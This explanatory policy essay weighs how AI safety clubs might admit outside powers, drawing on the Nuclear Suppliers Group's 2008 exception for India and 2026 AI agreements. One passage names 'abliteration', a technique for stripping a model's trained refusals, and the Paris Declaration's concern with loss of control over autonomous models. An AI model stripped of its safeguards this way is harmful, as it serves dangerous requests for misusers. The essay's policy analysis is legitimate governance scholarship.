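# How AI safety regimes could bring in major powers that did not found them

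## AI safety clubs and the major powers outside them

An AI safety club is a group of states that accept common rules for frontier AI and reserve some benefits for those that accept them. No complete club exists at the end of 2026, though governments have built pieces of one. An outside power is a state that has enough chips, models or influence to undercut such a club but is not a member, either because it declined to join or because it was not invited. The founders have to decide what to ask of it and what to offer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree by consensus on conditions for nuclear exports, faced a similar choice over India. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, but the NSG opened nuclear trade to it in 2008.

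### Why a few states could set the rules, and one could undo them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments signed in Paris in November, covers the dangers of cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear misuse; and loss of control over models that act on their own.

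Developers train such a model by running text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. Engineers measure this work in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter and every fragment of training text, so a model with one trillion parameters and ten trillion fragments of text needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. One advanced chip, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take almost five thousand years to do this. Twenty thousand such chips would finish in about three months, in a building that draws tens of megawatts.

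This explains the interest in compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Governments can't easily observe algorithms, but they can count chips, track them through customs and locate data centres. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators already presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Tracking compute has limits because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and because a trained model's weights are only a file, which a thief can copy or a developer can share anywhere.

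Few countries make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the leading processors, and American companies design most of them and train many of the strongest models. If the governments behind those companies agreed on a condition for access, most of the world would have to take it seriously. But those governments also depend on other countries. An article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), relayed the Financial Times' point that Washington is trying to reduce its reliance on parts of the supply chain that China controls, above all rare earths.

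A small state outside the rules can do only limited damage, because it has to buy its chips from someone inside. A state with its own chips and laboratories can train a model that the club's rules would have stopped, and an accident or attack with that model could cause harm beyond its borders. Its companies also avoid the cost and delay of safety testing, which gives companies inside the club an argument for dropping the tests. The state can also supply third countries with chips or models that the club has refused them. If its developers publish a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories mention one technique, "abliteration", which removes a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

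### What makes a group of states a club

The word "club" has a technical sense in economics that goes back to James Buchanan's work in the 1960s. A club good is something that members can share while keeping others out, such as a private swimming pool. Protection from an AI disaster is mostly a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it. A state that contributes nothing still benefits, so every state has some reason to leave the effort to others. A club works around this by reserving other benefits for states that contribute, such as chips, access to models, warnings about incidents, or a vote.

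An ordinary state's own conduct barely changes how safe the world is, so it joins if the value of the withheld benefits, *b*, is greater than what it gives up by obeying the rules, *c*.

For an outside power, *b* is small because it produces many of the benefits at home. The cost *c* may be very large, because accepting the rules could mean letting foreigners inspect data centres that also serve its armed forces. But its conduct affects how safe the world is, itself included, so joining also brings it a safety gain, *s*. It joins if *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, which will depend a good deal on how dangerous its leaders think frontier AI is. The existing members also gain from its entry, so they have a motive to offer it more or soften the rules, though smaller states, whose entry matters less, will notice if they do.

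A state can stand in more than two relations to a club:

| Status | Accepts the rules | Gets the withheld benefits | Has a say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adherent | Yes, by its own declaration | Only as far as members choose | No |
| Exempted outsider | In part, on negotiated terms | Yes, by special decision | No |
| Excluded outsider | No | No | No |

India became an exempted outsider of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2008. A country can gradually move from one status to another, and adherents and exempted outsiders often ask to become members.

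### What exists at the end of 2026

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is backed by the most valuable benefits. Governments signed it on 15 November 2026, days before the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. It is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. According to the think tank ITIF, seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and 25 had signed its founding declaration by August 2026.

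Reports differ on how many partners joined the United States in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) took the figure of eight from the Financial Times. The State Department's own list, published in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has nine, which makes ten governments with the United States: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The difference is probably Singapore, which is missing from the list by Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, that 박 (2026) reported in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow.

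The signatories agreed to jointly identify and protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on. The technologies range from software and know-how to raw materials and factory equipment whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage. The infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. Governments are also to enforce their existing national protections more strictly, and the declaration includes a proposal for five working groups. 凤凰网 noted that there is no shared list of controlled goods so far and no binding limit on exports. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that questions about implementation and monitoring were still open.

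None of the duties in the State Department's account covers how a signatory's own laboratories train, test or release models. The nearest thing to verification is a plan for checking cargo. In August the State Department invited bids for a system that would authenticate shipments cryptographically and direct customs officers to the risky ones. It would start in Panama and cost up to $50 million. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award. Such a system might show where chips went, but not what the buyer trained on them.

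If anything, Pax Silica's wider politics lean away from safety rules. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement under the initiative that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The founding declaration is also only a political statement. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites the European Commission's confirmation that the declaration has no legal force. It also cites French complaints that the project amounts to an attempt to "colonize Europe". Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which is friendlier to the project, lists similar criticisms, including the odd absence of Canada and Mexico.

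China is the most important absentee. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that the San Francisco text does not name China, but the passages on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer leave little doubt that the drafters had it in mind. Beijing read the text that way, and a foreign ministry spokesperson responded the next day that AI is the common property of humanity and that nobody should form closed circles around it. The official newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

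China had by then founded a body of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had publicly announced membership before that day. A Reuters report in AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), listed the signatories as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. These add up to 28. If China is the 29th, neither the United States nor any of the large EU states signed.

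The obligations of WAICO's members are much less clear. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) summarised the agreement as a set of purposes and principles: respect for the UN Charter, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and the development of AI in a safe and equitable direction. The headquarters will be in Shanghai. Neither China Daily nor Reuters mentioned any obligation to test models, report accidents or admit inspectors, or any benefit that WAICO would deny to non-members. However, the Chinese government has talked of spreading the gains from AI to poorer countries, which suggests what WAICO might one day offer.

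The Paris Declaration sets out actual safety rules. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it on 9 November with the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to keep mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents.

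Outsiders could roughly check some of this, such as whether evaluation results appear in the agreed format. The shutdown promise is harder to check because no international inspector will test the mechanisms, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories saw value in strengthening existing arrangements for incident reporting, but instead of setting up a new joint mechanism, they spoke only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the commitments lack teeth.

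The Paris group also isn't a real club, because a government that stays out doesn't lose access to chips, models or published results. Neither the United States nor China signed, so three of the largest American AI companies have made safety promises to foreign leaders that their own government has not joined. Someone building a real club might start with Japan and the United Kingdom, which signed in both Paris and San Francisco and could argue for tying the Paris rules to the San Francisco group's benefits. Washington would have to agree, since it leads Pax Silica, but it has shown little interest in such rules.

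Which state counts as the outside power depends on the club. China is outside the San Francisco group, the United States is outside WAICO, and both would start outside a club that grew out of the Paris Declaration. Positions also change. India, the outsider exempted in 2008, is among the first ten signatories in San Francisco. Officials in Beijing and Washington may therefore each see their own country as a founder and the other as the holdout, and may take terms the other side considers generous as a demand for submission.

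### Three positions and what divides them

Supporters of a negotiated exception would offer a particular outside power special terms in return for specific commitments, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with India. Supporters of criteria-based accession would publish one set of conditions and admit any state that meets them. A third camp would include rival powers from the start so that they help write the rules.

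These camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether the exception for India weakened the norms against the spread of nuclear weapons or drew a responsible state closer to them. The second is whether foreign inspectors could verify an outside power's commitments when much of what matters is software inside guarded buildings. The third is whether access to chips and models, including the chips that Washington allows American companies to sell to China, would keep an outside power to its word after it had received them. The fourth is whether a rival with a seat in the club would strengthen the rules or block every attempt to tighten them.

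## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 led to the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their exports only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada and the United States cut back their nuclear trade with India, and in 1975 the main supplier states met for the first time to agree on conditions for nuclear exports.

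### The rule that shut India out

The suppliers at first asked for safeguards only on the items they sold. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 the group adopted full-scope safeguards as its normal condition of supply. A country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state then had to open all its nuclear activities to the IAEA before it could buy reactors, fuel or most other nuclear goods.

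The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India therefore counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its weapons, as explained in *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group that opposed the India exception. India could meet the 1992 rule only by letting inspectors into its weapons plants, which in practice meant disarming. Israel and Pakistan, the other two states that never signed the NPT, were in the same position.

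In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again, and Pakistan responded with its first tests. In Resolution 1172, the UN Security Council called on both countries to join the NPT and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The Irish government was still citing the resolution eight years later (Oireachtas, 2006). Neither country joined either treaty, though both declared voluntary moratoriums on testing.

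### The bargain with Washington

The Bush administration wanted closer ties with India as a rising Asian power and was willing to change the nuclear rules to get them. In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* of 18 July 2005 (Bush and Singh, 2005), Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to "adjust international regimes" so that India could have full civil nuclear trade. Singh agreed that India would take on the same responsibilities, and acquire the same benefits, as other countries with advanced nuclear technology.

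In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. It would also keep its moratorium on testing, control its exports and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. The two governments stressed different things at home. Nicholas Burns, an American official, told reporters that Washington was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association. Ten days later Singh assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's strategic weapons programme.

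In March 2006 India presented its separation plan, which its Ministry of External Affairs published as *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). India would offer 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, for safeguards by 2014. This would raise the safeguarded share of thermal reactor capacity from 19% to 65%. IAEA safeguards agreements already covered six of the 14, so offering those conceded little. The other eight were Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each.

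The remaining eight power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. India agreed to shut down CIRUS in 2010. It also promised safeguards on future civilian reactors, but kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civilian. Under the plan's criteria, a facility could stay off the civilian list because it was inside a military site, even if it did no military work itself.

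India tied these commitments to assurances of fuel supply. The plan records American promises to write such assurances into the bilateral agreement, to help negotiate a fuel agreement with the IAEA and to support a strategic reserve that would last the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies failed, Washington and New Delhi would jointly convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. India would accept safeguards "in perpetuity", but the safeguards agreement would also let it take "corrective measures", which the plan does not define, if foreign fuel stopped.

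The American Congress answered with conditions of its own. The U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006), usually called the Hyde Act, allowed the president to waive the legal barriers to trade once he had determined that seven things had happened. India had to have:

- produced a credible separation plan and filed its declaration with the IAEA;
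- completed the legal steps before signature of a permanent safeguards agreement;
- made substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers;
- worked actively with Washington for a treaty on fissile material;
- supported efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology;
- taken steps to secure its nuclear materials and bring its export controls into line with international guidelines.

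The seventh condition was that the NSG had agreed by consensus to permit the trade.

Two other provisions of the Hyde Act mattered a great deal in Vienna. The waivers would lapse if the president determined that India had exploded another nuclear device. And American firms could export equipment for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel or making heavy water only to multinational facilities or programmes of certain kinds, because a state can use all three to make material for bombs. Congress also made it American policy to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if the United States cut off its own exports.

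### The safeguards agreement

NSG members had begun discussing the proposal soon after the separation plan appeared, and by February 2007 they had discussed it three times, according to the Irish government (Oireachtas, 2007). But they waited for India to agree terms with the IAEA, which Indian politics delayed. Singh's coalition depended on Communist parties that opposed closer relations with Washington, while the main opposition party, the BJP, worried about the deal's effect on India's weapons programme. Singh sent the draft agreement to the IAEA anyway, which led to a confidence vote that he won by 275 votes to 256 on 22 July 2008. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* noted that six lawmakers had been let out of jail to vote.

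The IAEA's board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August. IAEA (2008) described it as an "umbrella" agreement, to which India could add facilities over time. The agency had usually negotiated a separate agreement for each facility in states outside the NPT. The text did not list any facilities, and Pakistan complained that the board was being asked to approve safeguards without knowing where they would apply. India had circulated its separation plan to IAEA members a week before the vote, but doing so did not legally oblige it to list any particular reactor.

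The preamble mentioned the "corrective measures" but still did not define them. Indian officials argued that permanent safeguards depended on permanent supplies, which suggested that inspections could stop if fuel supplies stopped. An IAEA source told the Arms Control Association that a preamble creates no rights or obligations and that India could not end safeguards on its own. India and the agency never published a shared interpretation. The IAEA's *India Safeguards Agreement Signed* (2009) reported that India signed the agreement on 2 February 2009. India had secured the NSG's decision months earlier.

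### Three drafts and two meetings

The first US draft of an NSG decision, from March 2006, allowed a government to sell to India only as long as it was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. The draft that the United States submitted on 6 August 2008 dropped that condition and left only a duty to "maintain contact and consult through regular channels". Kimball (2008), who headed the Arms Control Association and published the August draft, attributed the change to Indian demands in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*.

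The 45 members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August but did not agree on an exception for India. Their meetings are confidential, but according to leaked reports, several countries had proposed more than 50 amendments. Some countries wanted nuclear trade to end if India tested a nuclear weapon. Others wanted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports, a requirement for an Additional Protocol or a periodic review of India's conduct. India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, rejected what he called "prescriptive conditionalities".

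*Thirty words that saved the day*, by the journalist Varadarajan (2008), is the most detailed account of the second meeting, held from 4 to 6 September. He relied heavily on Indian officials, but a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to his parliament (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2008) supports the account's main points. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. The European Union had no common position because France and the United Kingdom had backed the deal from the start.

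Two days before the meeting, Howard Berman, chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, released confidential answers in which the State Department had told Congress that US fuel assurances would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. The answers gave the six a good argument, and New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should require less of India than the United States did.

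India resolved the impasse by making a statement outside the NSG's text. According to Varadarajan, German diplomats had been suggesting one for a month. The Dutch minister told his parliament that he had proposed it to New Delhi after the August meeting. The Ministry of External Affairs issued it on the second day, 5 September, as *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (2008). In it, Mukherjee said that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", affirmed its policy of not using nuclear weapons first and promised that it would not be a source of sensitive technologies. He also said that India was interested in becoming a supplier, particularly of thorium-based fuel.

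India did not want the statement attached to the decision. The six welcomed the statement but still wanted the exception to depend on it, so the Dutch and Norwegians proposed referring to it in the opening words of the operative paragraph. India accepted this warily. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, was lobbying foreign officials by telephone, and American diplomats pressed the holdouts through the night. At two in the morning on Saturday, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided. All four had agreed to the exception by the time the meeting resumed at eleven.

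The group adopted the text by consensus. One diplomat told Reuters that it met with "complete silence". According to The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*, Ireland's foreign minister later said that his government had accepted the deal "reluctantly", though he pointed to "demonstrable improvements". New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, also defended the deal, saying in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that India's statement had met his country's concerns "to a significant degree".

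### What the members adopted

The decision of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008), which the IAEA circulated as document INFCIRC/734, has five paragraphs. The first states general aims, such as averting the further spread of nuclear weapons, and notes India's energy needs. In the second, the members "have taken note" of steps that India has "voluntarily taken" on seven commitments and actions:

- (a) India decided to separate its civilian facilities in phases and to declare them to the IAEA in accordance with the separation plan. The August draft had not mentioned the plan, and India resisted the addition.
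- (b) It concluded the safeguards agreement of 1 August, in accordance with the IAEA's standards and practices.
- (c) It committed itself to sign and adhere to an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities. India and the IAEA were still negotiating this, and it would give inspectors no access to the weapons programme.
- (d) It refrains from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technologies to states that lack them, and supports efforts to limit their spread.
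- (e) It set up a national system to control exports of nuclear goods.
- (f) It brought its control lists and guidelines into line with the NSG's and committed itself to adhere to the group's guidelines.
- (g) It continues its moratorium on testing and is ready to work towards a treaty on fissile material.

India had made all of these undertakings before 2008. The first three, which concern inspections of civilian sites, date from the joint statement of July 2005, and India's 2006 separation plan listed the last four as fulfilled. The list does not limit how many weapons India may build or how much fissile material it may produce for them.

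The third paragraph contains the exception. Clause 3(a) covers "trigger list" goods, which are made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel. Members "may transfer" these to India for peaceful purposes in facilities under IAEA safeguards, despite paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the group's guidelines. Paragraph 4(a) is the full-scope rule, 4(b) is a narrow exception for the safety of existing plants, and 4(c) exempts contracts from before April 1992. Clause 3(b) does the same for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. It sets aside the provisions under which suppliers consider whether a buyer belongs to the NPT and whether it runs nuclear plants without safeguards.

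All the other export conditions stayed in force, including the buyer's assurances of peaceful use, physical protection of the material and controls on passing it to third countries. Clause 3(a) expressly preserves paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, which cover sensitive exports. Under paragraph 6, suppliers should exercise restraint in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology and encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. Paragraph 7 requires a buyer of an enrichment plant to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

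The six had asked for an outright ban on exports of sensitive technology to India. India refused, and Argentina and Brazil had their own reasons for resisting limits on access to such technology. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States helped persuade the six to drop this demand by pointing to a separate negotiation, in which the group might soon allow such exports only to members of the NPT. Ireland then put on record its understanding that no member "currently intends" to sell India the technology. This statement described the members' plans in September 2008 but did not bind them later.

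The rest of the third paragraph sets duties for the members. Under clause 3(c), they must tell each other at each plenary meeting which trigger-list transfers to India they have approved. They are also invited, but not required, to share information about their bilateral agreements. Under clause 3(d), the members ask the chair to consult India and keep them informed. The earlier draft used the word "partnership", but the six refused to call a state outside the NPT a partner, so the final text uses "cooperation".

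Under clause 3(e), members consult regularly on "all aspects" of the decision. If any member considers that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", they have to meet and then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines. Paragraph 16, the group's general procedure for suspected violations, lists the explosion of a nuclear device as a reason for prompt consultation and ending transfers as a possible response. The decision's fourth paragraph covers India's part in future changes to the guidelines, and the fifth covers sending the text to the IAEA.

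### If India tested again

Nuclear testing was the issue that came closest to preventing the decision, although the word "test" appears in the India exception only once, where clause 2(g) mentions the moratorium. The six wanted the exception to be suspended if India tested again. India would not accept any such clause, and Varadarajan reported that Russia and France did not want a committee to force so large a decision on them. The Dutch delegation and its allies also pressed for a reference to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and the United States resisted that too.

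The six got the opening words of the third paragraph. The members adopted their policy "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", as India had reiterated them on 5 September, and "without prejudice to national positions thereon". The first phrase links the trade to the moratorium but does not specify what happens if India breaks it. Argentina and Brazil had asked for the second phrase to protect their views on enrichment and reprocessing. Indian officials thought it had a further use, because if some members ever demanded an end to supplies, others could cite it and decide for themselves.

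Several governments then read out statements explaining how they understood the decision. New Zealand expected that after an Indian test the exception would "become null and void". According to Kimball's *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"* (2008), Japan's position was that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Ten days later the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Adoption of the "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India"* (2008) repeated that the group had made its decision on the condition that India kept its commitments. The Netherlands declared the decision valid for as long as India kept them. Germany expected India to take steps beyond the moratorium, including ending its production of fissile material for weapons.

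Each of these statements committed only the government that made it. The Dutch minister told his parliament that a breach would lead "most" NSG members to stop cooperating, but Kimball named only nine of the 45 as having made statements. France and Russia, which had already negotiated preliminary agreements with India, were not among the nine. Indian officials, unlike the Japanese and Dutch, read the text to mean that supplies could end only by consensus.

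If India had tested a nuclear weapon in 2010, any member could have demanded a meeting, and the group would have had to hold it. A joint decision to stop all nuclear trade with India would have needed every member's agreement, so France or Russia could have blocked it. But the exception permits sales without requiring them, so New Zealand, Japan or the Netherlands could have stopped its own exports the same day. India would have lost some suppliers and perhaps kept others.

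India would probably have lost the United States as a supplier, because US law required a cutoff unless the president intervened. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) pointed out that American firms would then have had to leave while their foreign competitors could stay.

Congress argued over the same point when it took up the bilateral agreement, usually called the 123 agreement. Senators Dorgan and Bingaman proposed an amendment to clarify that American policy was to end the trade if India tested. The bill's managers called it unnecessary, and Senator Lugar said that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over". The Senate rejected the amendment and approved the agreement on 1 October by 86 votes to 13. The House had passed it four days earlier by 298 to 117.

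### A consultation instead of a vote

India had also sought a say in the rules it was promising to follow. The fourth paragraph of the American draft of August 2008 stated that "participation of India in the decisions regarding proposed amendments" would help India to implement them. The NSG decides by consensus, so any participant can block a decision. Kimball warned that the sentence would effectively give a non-member a veto.

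The adopted text replaced participation in decisions with "consultations with India", so India could comment on a new rule but not stop it. The chair is to consult India about changes to the guidelines and their implementation, and to report the outcome to the members. Some members tried to delete even the sentence saying that consultations would help India implement amendments, but the sentence stayed in.

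| Subject | What India gave | What India received | What the group withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors by 2014, and a promised Additional Protocol for civilian sites | Nuclear trade without safeguards on its other facilities | Any trade with those other facilities |
| Nuclear tests | A restated voluntary moratorium | No automatic end to trade after a test | Any guarantee that trade would continue after a test |
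| Enrichment and reprocessing | A promise not to spread the technologies to states without them | No explicit ban on buying them | An exemption from the guidelines' call for restraint |
| The group's rules | Adherence to the guidelines and control lists | Consultation with the chair about changes | A vote on future rules |

This mattered immediately because the group was discussing whether to export enrichment and reprocessing technology only to NPT members. If the group agreed to do so, India would lose the chance to buy the technology from any of its members, and its only formal recourse would be a conversation with the chair. India later applied for full membership, which would give it a veto of its own.

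## The case for a negotiated exception

American officials made the fullest case for the India exception because they had to persuade Congress to change the law. Nicholas Burns, who negotiated the July 2005 agreement, and Robert Joseph, who ran arms control policy at the State Department, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2005. Condoleezza Rice followed in April 2006. John Rood, the chief American negotiator in Vienna, testified in September 2008, twelve days after the NSG approved the exception.

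### Some obligations or none

Supporters of an exception started from the fact that India had told Washington it would keep its nuclear weapons. Joseph (2005) pointed out in *Prepared Remarks of Robert G. Joseph* that the NPT could admit India only as a state without them. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, called asking India to sign "a dead end" because nobody could amend the treaty to admit another nuclear-weapon state or realistically expect India to dismantle its arsenal.

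Keeping India out had not worked either. Rice (2006), in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, told senators that earlier policies "had no effect on India's development of nuclear weapons" and had not prevented the 1998 tests. Burns (2005), in *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, said that Washington had "no real influence" on whether India followed international standards because the two countries' civil nuclear industries did no business together. But exclusion had left India short of uranium, which the suppliers could still offer. Mukherjee (2008), in *Suo-Motu Statement by Mr. Pranab Mukherjee, Minister of External Affairs*, told parliament that the shortage was keeping India's power stations well below capacity.

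Some critics wanted India to do more in return, by ending its production of fissile material for weapons, ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty or joining the NPT. Joseph replied that such conditions "would likely be deal-breakers", and that it was better to secure what India had offered and ask for more later. He already had further requests in mind, including an early end to fissile production for weapons. Rice said India would never accept a cap on its arsenal that left out China and Pakistan.

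Joseph and Rice compared the bargain with the status quo, in which India had few obligations, while their critics compared it with what India might have conceded if Washington had held out longer. Nobody could settle that disagreement in 2005, and it would come up again in any negotiation with an AI power.

Supporters also had to explain why one exception would not lead to others. Burns cited India's thirty-year record of not sharing its nuclear technology, and told the senators that the administration did not plan to make the same offer to any other country. Joseph stressed that the United States would ask only for a policy decision about India and leave the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule in place.

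### Rood's forecast

Rood (2008), in *Statement of John C. Rood*, repeated the separation plan's forecast that the safeguarded share of India's reactor capacity would rise from 19% to 65% by 2014. He added that it could reach 80% if India built as many new civilian reactors as it planned, using both foreign and Indian designs. India could not use any reactor on the civilian list for weapons, but it had a reason to make the list long because only listed facilities could receive foreign fuel and equipment. Joseph had quoted India's foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, as saying that it made "no sense" to keep civilian facilities off the list if India wanted as much cooperation as possible.

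These percentages measure electricity capacity, not how much bomb material India could make elsewhere. India could go from 65% to 80% without opening another existing reactor to inspectors, if it expanded its total capacity by three-quarters and put every new reactor on the civilian list. For every 100 units of capacity at the start, the 35 closed to inspectors would then be 35 out of 175, or 20%.

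Srivastava went further and expected about 90% of all Indian facilities to come under safeguards over time, assuming India would build all its future power reactors in the civilian complex. India had not promised this. Singh (2006), in *Suo-Motu Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh*, had told parliament that India would "not be constrained in any way" in building future facilities, civilian or military.

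### The view from New Delhi

Singh's speech is the best guide to what the Indian government thought it was agreeing to. Singh said there would be "no capping of our strategic programme" and that the separation plan left enough fissile material for current and future weapons needs. India would open its civilian reactors in return for fuel, technology and an end to its nuclear isolation. The American and Indian accounts are compatible, though they sound contradictory, because the bargain left the weapons programme alone. The text of the separation plan printed by Outlook India records both sides' agreement that the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme".

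India's leaders also cared about status. On the day of the NSG's decision, Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". Sood (2018), in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, traces the resentment behind that phrase to the 1970s and 1980s, when Indian officials saw export controls as a kind of neo-colonialism in which rich countries kept civilian technology from poor ones while enlarging their own arsenals.

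That attitude had begun to change well before 2005. Indian officials learned that dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers were reaching Iran and Iraq, where armies had used chemical weapons, and in the 1990s India introduced its own export controls. After 2003 it tightened them in a staged exchange with Washington, which lifted sanctions on some Indian organisations. So by the time of the exception, India was partly promising to continue policies it had adopted for its own reasons. Such promises require little new action, but a government is more likely to keep them.

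The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* (2010) turned the bargain into a general principle, arguing that India should have rights and responsibilities broadly equivalent to those of NPT members without having to sign the treaty. The conservative American think tank saw the exception as a step towards full Indian membership of the NSG and three similar export-control groups. It asked whether those groups exist to push states into the NPT or to limit the spread of dangerous technology. If they exist to limit the spread, a capable exporter is more useful inside them than outside. The think tank also pointed out that France had helped to found the NSG before it joined the treaty.

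The Heritage Foundation overstated its case when it wrote that the deal and the exception compelled India to meet the same standards as the nuclear-armed members of the NPT. Squassoni (2008) noted in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that those five states had stopped producing fissile material for weapons, but India had not.

### India's undertakings in AI terms

The reasoning applies to AI only if the outside power will build frontier models whatever the club does. India had tested nuclear weapons seven years before Bush made his offer, so Rice could take it as settled that exclusion had failed. But exclusion might still slow down a state that is short of advanced chips.

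Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI exception on the Indian model. Writers who draw on nuclear history have focused more on the general rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China jointly in charge from the beginning. The AI version of the Indian exception that follows is therefore only an illustration. It condenses the commitments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision into six and assumes a club that offers chips and models for civilian use to a state with its own laboratories.

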